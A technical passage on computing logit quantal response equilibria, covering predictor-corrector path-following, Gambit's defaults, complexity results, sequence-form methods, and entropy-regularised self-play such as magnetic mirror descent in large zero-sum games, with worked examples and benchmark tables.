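The principal branch leads from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium, so a computer can find that equilibrium by following the branch in small steps. Solving the QRE equations just once, at a very large λ, usually fails.

### Why one big step fails

The simplest way to solve the equations at a fixed λ is to guess a profile, compute everyone's logit response to it, then compute the responses to those responses, and so on. This method can go wrong, as it does in a matching-pennies game from a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs. The game is the worked example in *Quantal response equilibria*, a tutorial for the free game-theory software Gambit. The row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player wins 1.1141 at (Up, Left) and 0.2785 at (Down, Right), the column player wins 1.1141 in the other two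 cases, and the loser gets nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, Up has probability 0.5 and Left has probability 0.2.

Repeated logit responses converge to the QRE at λ = 2 but not at λ = 3, because there each response overshoots by more than the last. At λ = 10 the QRE is about (0.56, 0.22), where the first number is the probability of Up, but repeated responses from uniform play soon cycle through points near (0.06, 0), (0.06, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0).

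Other direct methods also have numerical problems. One minimises the sum of squared differences between each probability and the logit response, but Bland and Turocy point out that this roughly squares the condition number, which measures how much a calculation magnifies small errors. A condition number of a million becomes a trillion, and ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about 16 digits. Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the equations, needs a starting point close to the solution. At large λ the logit response is almost flat except where two payoffs are nearly equal, where it is almost vertical, so a linear approximation is good only over a tiny region.

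Even if the solver converges, it may find the wrong solution. The normal form of the entry game has three logit QREs at λ = 100, and only one is on the principal branch. Tracing from λ = 0 avoids both problems, because the first solution is known exactly and each later solution is close to the one before it.

### Predictor and corrector

The standard tracing algorithm works with log-probabilities, ρᵢⱼ = ln pᵢⱼ. For each player i it uses the equations

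ρᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − ρᵢⱼ − λ[uᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(p) − uᵢⱼ(p)] = 0 and Σⱼ exp(ρᵢⱼ) − 1 = 0.

The first equation compares neighbouring strategies in the player's list, and the second makes the probabilities sum to one. A game with J strategies in total has J equations in J + 1 unknowns, the extra unknown being λ, so the solutions normally form curves.

Write m for the list of all the unknowns, H(m) = 0 for the equations, and H′(m) for the Jacobian, the matrix of their derivatives. At a point m on the curve, each round has two stages:

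1. The predictor finds the tangent, a vector v of length 1 with H′(m)v = 0, and moves a distance h along it to m + hv.
2. The corrector returns to the curve by Newton's method, replacing m with m − H′(m)⁺H(m) until the equations hold closely enough. The symbol ⁺ denotes the Moore–Penrose inverse, which picks the shortest step that solves the linear approximation.

Suppose both players in a coordination game get 3 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 otherwise. The players behave alike on the branch, so three unknowns are enough: the log-probabilities of A and B, and λ. Against uniform play, A's expected payoff is 0.5 higher than B's, so the tangent raises A's log-probability and lowers B's by 0.25 each per unit of λ.

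A step of length 0.53 reaches λ = 0.5, with predicted probabilities of 0.567 for A and 0.441 for B. These sum to 1.008, and the true probability of A at λ = 0.5 is 0.65. The first Newton correction gives λ = 0.367 with probabilities 0.592 and 0.410. The second gives λ = 0.378 with probabilities 0.588 and 0.412, which satisfy the equations to within about 0.0002. Because the corrector changes λ as well as the probabilities, the user can't choose in advance the values of λ at which points on the path are computed.

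The prediction was too low because the tangent at λ = 0 reflects only current payoffs. Bland and Turocy divide the tangent into a payoff effect and a strategic effect. Under the payoff effect alone, each log-probability changes at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the player's average payoff, a rule known in biology as the replicator dynamics. The strategic effect comes from changes in the other players' strategies. With only one decision-maker, there is no strategic effect, so the predictor gets every log-odds exactly right and the corrector only rescales the probabilities.

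Logarithms also keep very small probabilities within the computer's range. At λ = 1,000, an action whose expected payoff is 1 lower than the best action's has a probability exp(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, times that of the best action. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds this ratio to zero but can represent its logarithm, −1,000.

### Step lengths, turning points and forks

The algorithm measures its steps by arclength, the distance travelled along the curve, because λ does not always rise along it. In the normal form of the entry game with a fight payoff of −3.1, for example, the branch turns back at λ ≈ 2.31. A program that always increased λ would find no nearby solution past that point. An algorithm that steps by arclength can continue through the turn, where the tangent's λ component reaches zero and then becomes negative.

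The step length must vary because the curve is infinitely long. Usually, the next step is made longer if the corrector converged quickly and shorter if it was slow or failed. A branch that is almost straight in log-probabilities therefore takes few steps to follow, even when λ is very large.

At a fork the direction is ambiguous. Goeree and colleagues warn that path-following generally has trouble there, but in Bland and Turocy's experience the algorithm usually goes straight through. The program can detect the fork because the computed tangent reverses sign. If it doesn't check for the reversal, it will turn back and get stuck at the fork. In the small tree with a hidden first move, going straight through at λ = 1 means staying at uniform play, so the program would report the mixed equilibrium and miss both pure ones.

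The algorithm also needs a known point on any branch it follows, which is easy to find for the principal branch but hard for the others. In *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, Bland (2026) searches for such points by constructing a probability density over strategy profiles that is highest where the QRE equations hold, then drawing samples from it from several starting points. In an asymmetric game of chicken with three logit QREs at λ = 1.5, the samples gather around all three. This method is less precise than the predictor-corrector method and needs more computation, and Bland recommends it only where the predictor-corrector method can't easily reach the branch of interest.

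### Beliefs at points that play hardly ever reaches

For a game tree, the agent QRE equations replace the normal-form ones, with one log-probability for each action at each information set. Expected payoffs now depend on beliefs, and at large λ a belief may be the ratio of two tiny probabilities. Suppose play reaches the two nodes of an information set with probabilities exp(−1,000) and exp(−1,001). Standard floating-point arithmetic rounds both to zero, so direct division gives 0/0. The logarithms differ by 1, so the belief in the first node can be computed from them as 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73.

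Turocy's 2005 algorithm computed Nash equilibria of finite games. In 2010, he showed that the logarithmic transformation makes it practical to follow agent QREs far enough to approximate a sequential equilibrium, including its beliefs.

Gambit implements both algorithms. For a game tree it uses behaviour strategies and agent QRE by default, and a switch selects the reduced normal form instead. The first step has length 0.03, and each later step may be at most 10% longer or shorter than the last. Fully mixed play normally determines beliefs at every information set, but not at one that can be reached only through a chance move with probability zero. By convention, Gambit treats all the nodes in such a set as equally likely.

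The program stops when no player's regret exceeds 10⁻⁸ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. A player's regret is the amount they could gain by switching to a best response. These defaults remain in the 2026 documentation for Gambit 16.6.0.

### A run that ends at the wrong plan

The same documentation includes the output of a run on the reduced normal form of the game in Figure 2 of Selten's 1975 paper. Readers can check the answer using the payoffs in Gambit's catalogue of games. Player 1 can stop, for payoffs of (1, 1), or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop, for (0, 2), or continue, after which player 1 chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 3).

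By backward induction, player 1 would take (2, 0) at the end. Player 2 would therefore get 0 from continuing and 2 from stopping, so player 2 would stop. Player 1 would then get 0 from continuing and 1 from stopping, so player 1 stops at once. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, both players plan to stop with probability 1.

The printed path starts from uniform play over three plans for player 1 and two for player 2. These rows are from the listing, rounded:

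| λ | Player 1 stops | Player 1 continues, then takes (0, 3) | Player 1 continues, then takes (2, 0) | Player 2 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.5000 |
| 0.0229 | 0.3359 | 0.3283 | 0.3358 | 0.5020 |
| 0.1393 | 0.3489 | 0.3035 | 0.3476 | 0.5136 |
| 735,615 | 1 | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.500016 |
| 1,077,014 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.500011 |

The first step has length 0.03 but raises λ by only 0.023, because the log-probabilities change too. Near the end, each λ is 1.1 times the previous one, the fastest growth the default settings allow.

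Player 2 still stops with probability close to 1/2 at λ above one million, and this is not a numerical error. Let x be the probability that player 1 continues and then takes (2, 0). The probability of continuing and taking (0, 3) is negligible by this stage, so player 2's log-odds of stopping are 2λx, and the probability of stopping is about 1/2 + λx/2. Player 1's expected payoff from continuing and then taking (2, 0) is therefore λx less than from stopping, so the logit rule requires ln x ≈ −λ²x. At the last λ in the table, the solution is x ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and player 2's probability of stopping exceeds 1/2 by 0.000011, which matches the printed output. Both x and this excess go to zero as λ grows.

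In the exact limit, player 1 stops for certain and player 2 stops with probability 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, since continuing and then taking (2, 0) would also give player 1 an expected payoff of 1. It is not subgame perfect, because player 2 should stop for certain if player 1 continues. Gambit's *Command-line tools*, an older manual, lists only one pure equilibrium for this game, and in it player 2 stops for certain.

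The default agent form is already close to the right answer at λ = 5. Player 1 would take (2, 0) at the last move with probability 0.99995, player 2 stops with probability 0.99995, and player 1 stops at the start with probability 0.993. The default is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a sensible plan for player 2.

Maximum regret can be small despite this problem. At the end of the printed run, player 2 could gain only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ by changing plans before the game starts, but could gain 1 if player 1 did continue. The current stopping rule, introduced in version 16.2.0, would end the run when regret fell below 3 × 10⁻⁸, at a λ of about 24,000, so the listing probably predates that version. Ending the run there would not change the conclusion, because player 2's probability of stopping is already within 0.0004 of 1/2.

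### What the computation costs

Following the branch to its end produces a Nash equilibrium, so it can't be easier than finding one. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, which lies at the end of a path that may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of these problems. Bland and Turocy add that deciding whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, which makes it hard to be sure that one has found every branch.

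With three or more players, every equilibrium of a game may involve irrational probabilities, so an algorithm can only approximate them. The corresponding complexity class is FIXPₐ, where the task is to find a point close to an actual equilibrium, not merely one with low regret. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proved that, in terms of these classes, even a normal-form proper equilibrium of a game tree is no harder to find than a Nash equilibrium. The problem had been open for two decades because proper equilibrium requires ranking complete plans by payoff, and a tree can have exponentially many plans.

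These results concern finding any equilibrium of the required kind, but finding the one at the end of a particular path can be harder. In 2011 Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani proved that computing the equilibrium chosen by Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof does not cover the logit branch, but it is a reason not to expect a general shortcut to the end of such a path.

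Worst-case results are of little use for predicting running time on the modest-sized, structured games that experimenters use. Bland and Turocy report that most of the running time in these games is spent computing expected payoffs, and especially their derivatives in the Jacobian. Every strategy has positive probability at finite λ, so the program cannot skip any combination of strategies in these calculations.

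With five players and ten strategies each, there are 100,000 strategy combinations. A straightforward program makes 500,000 visits to compute the expected payoffs, visiting every combination once for each player. The Jacobian also needs the effect of each player's choice on each other player's payoffs, which takes another two million visits, 100,000 for each of the 20 ordered pairs of players. The linear algebra, on a 50-by-51 matrix, takes little time in comparison.

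Most of this computation is unnecessary in two-player games. Each player's expected payoff is linear in the other's probabilities, so its derivatives are constant entries in the payoff table. The same holds for polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. In Bland and Turocy's example, a two-bidder auction with 50 possible valuations per bidder and 100 possible bids per valuation, their code traces the branch in around 20 minutes on an ordinary machine.

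For other games the programmer can exploit the game's structure. In an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their own bid, the difference in payoff between two neighbouring bids depends only on how often the opponent makes those two bids, so most entries in the Jacobian are zero. An approximate Jacobian may also be good enough, because the predictor only has to land where the corrector can converge, and the corrector can do so with inexact derivatives, although it takes more iterations. The steps are then shorter, but each requires less computation.

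### A problem the size of the tree

For normal-form QRE on a large tree, the sequence form avoids listing every plan. Its variables are realisation weights, one for each sequence of a player's own actions. The weight γ(s) is the product of that player's behaviour probabilities along the sequence s. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set h the weights satisfy

Σₐ γ(s_h a) = γ(s_h),

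where s_h is the sequence that leads to h and s_h a adds the action a. Given everyone else's weights, a player's expected payoff is linear in their own.

A player has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus the empty sequence. In the one-card poker game, each player has 26 information sets with two actions each, which gives 67 million pure strategies but only 53 sequences. In a very small game, the sequence form can be larger than the list of plans. Player 1 in Selten's game, for example, has five sequences but only three reduced plans. The number of plans multiplies when a player has many information sets in parallel, such as one for each card they might hold, because a plan must specify an action at each.

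Written in terms of these weights, the dilated entropy that reproduces logit choice over plans is

D(γ) = −Σₕ Σₐ γ(s_h a) ln[γ(s_h a)/γ(s_h)].

Each player maximises expected payoff plus (1/λ)D(γ), taking the others' weights as given. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any number of players, the equilibria of a problem of this form match those of the perturbed logit variant on the reduced normal form. Ordinary logit QRE is the special case with no perturbation and a uniform starting lottery over plans.

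The solution works backwards through the tree. Let g(a) be the payoff from end points that the player can reach after a without another move of their own, weighted by the probabilities of the other players' and chance's moves. If h′ runs over the player's next information sets after a, the value of h is

V(h) = (1/λ) ln Σₐ exp(λ[g(a) + Σ_h′ V(h′)]).

The bracket is the value of action a, and the player chooses a with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times that value.

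This log-sum-exp formula is the maximum of expected payoff plus (1/λ) times entropy. It also does the counting that would otherwise need a list of plans. Suppose an action leads to two parallel information sets, one with payoffs a and b and the other with payoffs c and d. At λ = 1 the corresponding term is

(exp(a) + exp(b))(exp(c) + exp(d)),

and multiplying it out gives four exponentials, one for each of the four plans. With ten such information sets, ten sums of two terms replace a single sum of 1,024 terms. Agent QRE needs no such shortcut, since it never refers to plans.

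In zero-sum games, the two players' maximisation problems combine into one min-max problem with a unique solution at each λ, so there is no need to trace a path to select one. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, replaced their earlier Newton solver with one that alternates between the players' smoothed best responses, each computed directly from the structure of the tree. This avoids solving large linear systems, and Ling and colleagues report speed-ups of orders of magnitude. They also let the precision differ between information sets.

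### Timings for the perturbed variant

Hou and colleagues compared two sequence-form versions of the perturbed variant with the original normal-form method. One version uses dilated entropy directly. The other rewrites it as a weighted sum of ordinary entropies, which changes the equations but not the path. All three methods use predictor and corrector steps. They were tested on 20 random games of each size, with three or four players moving in turn and payoffs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. A run failed if it exceeded a time or iteration limit.

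| Players, longest history, actions | Dilated entropy: median seconds (failures) | Rewritten entropy: median seconds (failures) | Normal form: median seconds (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 2 | 8.1 (5%) | 8.0 (5%) | 340.1 (5%) |
| 3, 6, 2 | 34.1 (5%) | 39.4 (0%) | none (100%) |
| 3, 7, 2 | 226.5 (10%) | 574.1 (30%) | none (100%) |
| 3, 8, 2 | 1,753.0 (45%) | none (95%) | none (100%) |
| 4, 10, 2 | 8.9 (5%) | 8.6 (0%) | none (100%) |
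| 4, 50, 2 | 591.4 (25%) | 740.2 (20%) | none (100%) |

The sequence form is much faster, and not only because it has fewer unknowns. In the smallest games, the normal-form system was slightly smaller but took about 40 times as long. Its median number of iterations was 314, compared with 194 for dilated entropy, so most of the difference comes from the time each iteration takes. This fits Bland and Turocy's observation about expected payoffs, although Hou and colleagues don't break down the running time this way.

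These games are still small. Eight moves with two actions each give at most 256 end points, and nearly half of the runs with dilated entropy failed at that size. The four-player games allow histories of 50 moves only because their trees are sparse. A full binary tree of that depth would have about 10¹⁵ end points. The two entropy formulas are mathematically equivalent but performed differently. Dilated entropy was usually faster, but the rewritten version failed less often in most of the four-player configurations.

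The method follows a parameter t as it falls from 1 to 0, with λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1. A run counted as successful once t fell below 0.0001, where λ exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. Even a successful run does not necessarily rule out player 2's coin toss in Selten's game. The coin toss satisfies normal-form perfection because player 2 is indifferent if player 1 trembles towards (0, 3) twice as often as towards (2, 0).

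### Accuracy for sequential equilibria

Computing a sequential equilibrium requires the agent form. Cao and Dang say that Turocy's method may have difficulty reaching such an equilibrium with the desired accuracy. Near-ties in payoff are one likely cause. If two actions differ in payoff by 0.001, the probability of the worse one does not fall below 0.001 until λ is about 6,900, even if the rest of the game is easy. Beliefs later in the tree and other players' choices may depend on that probability.

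Cao and Dang's alternative first fixes a small number γ, which controls a perturbation of the game, and lets a second number ε go to zero. They call the result a perfect γ-sequential equilibrium, and a limit of such equilibria as γ goes to zero is a sequential equilibrium. To compute one, they give the player at each information set a strictly convex problem with an entropy term that keeps every action's probability positive, and follow a smooth path of solutions. Despite the entropy term, these solutions are not logit QREs, so the behavioural interpretation of λ does not apply to the path.

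### Paths without noise

Path-following methods for computing equilibria predate QRE. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by moving from corner to corner of regions defined by linear inequalities, as the simplex method does in linear programming. It reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps, whereas the QRE branch approaches one as λ grows. Robert Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller independently extended the algorithm to more than two players in 1971, but the equations are then no longer linear. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel applied a related algorithm to the sequence form of two-player extensive-form games. Gambit includes a linear complementarity solver of this kind for two-player games.

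Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson's global Newton method, published in 2003, perturbs payoffs instead of behaviour. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* explains that the method changes the payoffs in a chosen direction until the game has a unique equilibrium, then traces the equilibria back to the original game. The path may pass through the original game several times, so one run can find several equilibria, though not necessarily all of them, and different directions can lead to different equilibria. Bland and Turocy describe the method as appealing but sometimes quite slow. They note that approximating the game by a sequence of polymatrix games is usually much faster when it converges.

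The intermediate points on the logit branch are QREs of the game being studied, whereas those on a global Newton path are equilibria of other games. An experimenter can therefore compare points on the logit branch with data, and a single run gives both the fitted λ and the selected equilibrium. Someone who needs only an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum extensive-form game has less reason to trace the branch. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed how to solve such games by linear programming on the sequence form, and Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, modified the linear programs so that the solution is also a sequential equilibrium.

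## Entropy-regularised learning in large zero-sum games

Linear programming on the sequence form needs the whole game in memory, which is impossible for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move. Programs for games of this size learn by self-play, shifting probability towards the actions that do well against their own current strategy. Self-play often fails to converge unless the program adds an entropy term to each player's payoff, and with that term the solution is a QRE. The programmer chooses λ to keep learning stable, without assuming that the players make mistakes.

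### Why there is only one solution

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever player 1 wins, player 2 loses. Let u(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff when the players use strategies x and y. With the entropy terms, both players' problems fit into a single function:

G(x, y) = u(x, y) + (1/λ)H(x) − (1/λ)H(y).

Player 1 chooses x to maximise G and player 2 chooses y to minimise it. Because neither player can affect the other's entropy, each solves the usual logit problem. G is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, so each player has exactly one best reply to any strategy of the other.

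Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) were both logit QREs. Then

G(x, y) ≥ G(x′, y) ≥ G(x′, y′) ≥ G(x, y′) ≥ G(x, y).

Each inequality holds because one player is playing a best reply. The chain starts and ends with the same value, so all its values are equal, and x and x′ are both best replies to y. The best reply to y is unique, so x = x′, and the same argument gives y = y′.

The coordination game with payoffs of 3 and 2 has three logit QREs at λ = 3, even though each player's problem is also strictly concave. The chain of inequalities does not apply because the game has no single function that one player maximises and the other minimises.

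In an extensive-form game, the argument applies to normal-form QRE, with dilated entropy as H, but not to agent QRE, where each agent's objective includes only the entropy of its own choice.

### Why plain self-play goes in circles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1's expected payoff is 4q − 2 higher from heads than from tails, and player 2's is 2 − 4p higher.

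Under the multiplicative-weights rule, each player adds η times this payoff difference to their log-odds of heads after every round, where η is the step size. When the steps are very small, ln(p(1 − p)) changes at a rate proportional to (1 − 2p)(4q − 2) and ln(q(1 − q)) at a rate proportional to (1 − 2q)(2 − 4p). These rates sum to zero, so the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. The product equals 1/16 at the equilibrium p = q = 1/2 and is smaller everywhere else, so play that starts elsewhere never reaches the equilibrium. From (0.8, 0.5), play moves through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), then returns to the start. With larger steps, play spirals outwards.

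In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), Perolat, Munos and colleagues proved that a family of learning rules including this one also keeps returning near its starting point in zero-sum game trees if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability. The average of play over time does converge, and older algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) output that average. But strategies stored in neural networks are hard to average, so programmers want the latest strategy itself to converge.

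The entropy term pulls each player's log-odds back towards zero, in proportion to their size. This makes p(1 − p)q(1 − q) rise whenever play is away from the equilibrium, so play spirals in towards it instead of looping.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, turned this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). In each round, both players compute the expected payoff uₜ(a) of every action a against the opponent's current strategy. Each then replaces their own strategy πₜ with the π that maximises

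Σₐ π(a)uₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here α = 1/λ is the temperature. KL(π, ρ) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far π is from ρ, and is zero only when they are equal. The first penalty keeps the strategy near a fixed reference strategy ρ, the "magnet". If ρ is uniform, that penalty is the entropy term plus a constant. The second penalty limits how far the strategy moves in one round.

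The maximum has a closed form:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(ηuₜ(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

With two actions and a uniform magnet, each player adds η times the payoff difference to their log-odds and divides the result by 1 + αη. Setting α = 0 gives multiplicative weights. If the log-odds stop changing, they must equal the payoff difference divided by α, which is the logit response.

The table follows matching pennies from (0.8, 0.5) with η = 0.5. Each pair gives p first, then q.

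| Round | Multiplicative weights (α = 0) | MMD (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.47, 0.12 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.07, 0.50 | 0.38, 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.33, 0.96 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.95, 0.89 | 0.53, 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.98, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.49 |

Sokota and colleagues proved that after t rounds, the KL distance from the QRE to the current strategies is at most

(1/(1 + ηα))ᵗ

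times the initial distance, provided that η ≤ α/L². In a one-shot game, L is the largest absolute payoff in the table. The condition on η is needed because both players respond to a strategy that the opponent is about to abandon. The resulting error is of order η²L², while the pull of the magnet is of order ηα, and the condition ensures that the pull is at least as strong. In matching pennies L = 1, so η = α = 0.5 is just allowed, and the distance shrinks by at least a fifth per round. Near the equilibrium it shrinks by almost exactly that much, so the guarantee cannot be improved for this game.

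The guarantee weakens quickly as the temperature falls. With the largest permitted step and L = 1, halving the distance takes up to 70 rounds at α = 0.1 and up to about 6,900 at α = 0.01, so reducing α tenfold raises the bound about a hundredfold.

### Which equilibrium the algorithm finds on a tree

On a game tree, the same update leads to different equilibria depending on how the program defines an action's payoff. In the table, ρ(h) is again the probability that chance and the other player allow play to reach h.

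| Version | Equilibrium | Precision at information set h | Does later entropy count as payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realisation weights with dilated entropy | Reduced normal-form QRE | λρ(h) | Yes, the player's own |
| Ordinary expected payoffs at each information set | Agent QRE | λ | No |
| Expected payoffs that include entropy | "MiniMaxEnt" equilibrium | λ | Yes, the player's own minus the opponent's |

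The exponential rate applies to the version with dilated entropy. For agent QRE, Sokota and colleagues showed only that the QREs are the update's fixed points. They had no proof that the update converges to them, but it did in all four small games they tried. They checked their normal-form solutions against Gambit's in the two smallest games. In the other two, which have 8,000 to 9,300 decision points, Gambit had difficulty computing the QREs.

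A MiniMaxEnt player prefers parts of the game tree where they will have many options and the opponent few. Perolat and colleagues proved that a related continuous-time learning rule converges exponentially to an equilibrium of this kind.

Most large programs work with expected payoffs at individual information sets, because these can be estimated from sampled games. They train a neural network by policy gradient, which adjusts the network's weights to make more successful actions more likely. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a method of this type approaches a regularised equilibrium in zero-sum extensive-form games. The proof covers the best strategy found so far, which may not be the latest.

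### From a QRE to a Nash equilibrium

With a fixed temperature and magnet, MMD converges to a QRE. In a one-shot game, neither player can then gain more than α ln K by deviating, but the gain is usually not zero. There are two ways to remove this gain.

Annealing lowers α as learning proceeds. The step size η must also fall to satisfy η ≤ α/L², but neither can fall too fast. If L = 1 and α = η = 1/t in round t, the product of the guaranteed reduction factors stays above 0.27 however many rounds are run, so learning could stall before reaching the equilibrium. If both fall like 1/√t instead, the product goes to zero.

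The other way is to keep α fixed and move the magnet. Perolat and colleagues start with a uniform reference strategy π₀ and solve the regularised game to get π₁. They then use π₁ as the reference, solve again to get π₂, and so on. In a one-shot zero-sum game with a Nash equilibrium π* that uses every action,

KL(π*, πₖ) ≤ KL(π*, πₖ₋₁) − KL(πₖ, πₖ₋₁).

The distance to π* therefore falls in every round by at least the size of the move. If the strategy stops moving, it equals its reference, so the penalty has no effect there and the players are in equilibrium in the original game. For a single player with fixed payoffs, k rounds at precision λ give exactly the logit choice at precision kλ, so moving the reference raises the effective precision without weakening the penalty.

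Perolat and colleagues illustrate regularised learning with a biased version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 10 instead of 1 when both players show tails. In the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 11/13 (about 0.846). The table shows the results of applying the moving reference to this game with α = 1. Exploitability is the average amount the two players could gain by switching to a best reply, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

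| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | KL distance to Nash | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.528 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.092 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |

If the reference stayed uniform, play would stay at the round 1 strategies. Moving the reference brings the players closer to the equilibrium every round. Exploitability still rises in round 3, because player 1 crosses to the side of the equilibrium where an error raises exploitability 5.5 times as much as an equal error on the other side.

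For extensive-form games, Perolat and colleagues proved convergence to a Nash equilibrium only when every equilibrium uses all actions, and conjectured it for the rest. The proof therefore excludes most large games, which contain actions that no sensible player would use. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) nevertheless cites the convergence guarantee as one reason to prefer the moving reference to MMD with a fixed magnet.

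The two best-known Stratego programs use regularisation differently. DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds the penalty to the rewards, trains until the strategy roughly settles, makes that strategy the new reference and repeats. This method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), brought DeepNash to the level of human experts without search during play. DeepNash's successor Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), anneals, using strong regularisation and large updates early in self-play and weak regularisation and small updates late, as the condition on η would suggest. Ataraxos reached superhuman strength, but it also searches during play, so the comparison does not show that annealing is better.

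### Measured exploitability

A strategy can beat every available opponent and still have an undiscovered weakness, so winning matches does not show that it is close to equilibrium. Exploitability measures the worst case, but computing it exactly requires a pass through the whole game, so early papers mostly used tiny games. In 2020, Perolat and colleagues reached an exploitability of 0.05 with a neural network in Leduc poker, which uses six cards. In 2022, tabular MMD, which stores a separate strategy for each information set, matched or beat basic CFR in small games, both with annealing and with a moving magnet. CFR+, an improved variant of CFR, was still the strongest.

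Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made exact measurement possible for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each. The games are a version of liar's dice and four versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces. The study compared seven learning algorithms in about 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Three were policy-gradient methods with an entropy bonus (MMD and the general-purpose algorithms PPO and PPG). The others were R-NaD and three methods (NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER) derived from older game-solving algorithms. The three policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four outperformed them.

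PPO had a poor reputation in large zero-sum games, probably because it was used with too little entropy. The best entropy coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. With a fixed coefficient, PPO and similar methods in principle target an agent QRE, because the entropy bonus applies to each choice separately and does not enter later payoffs. However, the coefficient does not directly give λ, because the software rescales estimated payoffs before each update.

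Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one representative of each older family, and that all the algorithms were still improving at 10 million steps. For games that fit in memory, tabular solvers are still much more accurate than the neural networks. In a check against earlier results, MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden noughts and crosses and 0.20 in hidden Hex, while tabular variants of CFR reached 0.0004 and 0.0006 in the same games after 512 passes.

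These benchmarks also demand little exploration, as *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) compared two forms of PPO on games in which good actions are harder to find. One form has an annealed pull towards uniform play, and the other has a pull towards a slowly updated average of the network's own past weights. They took three small games and made a second version of each by adding a forfeit action that is worse than any normal outcome. In a third version, players must walk across a grid to select an action and forfeit if they fail to arrive in time. The table gives final exploitability, averaged over 24 runs.

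| Game | Uniform reference, linear annealing | Uniform reference, power-law annealing | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 |
| Goofspiel (4 cards) | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 |
| Goofspiel with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
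| Rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 |
| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 |

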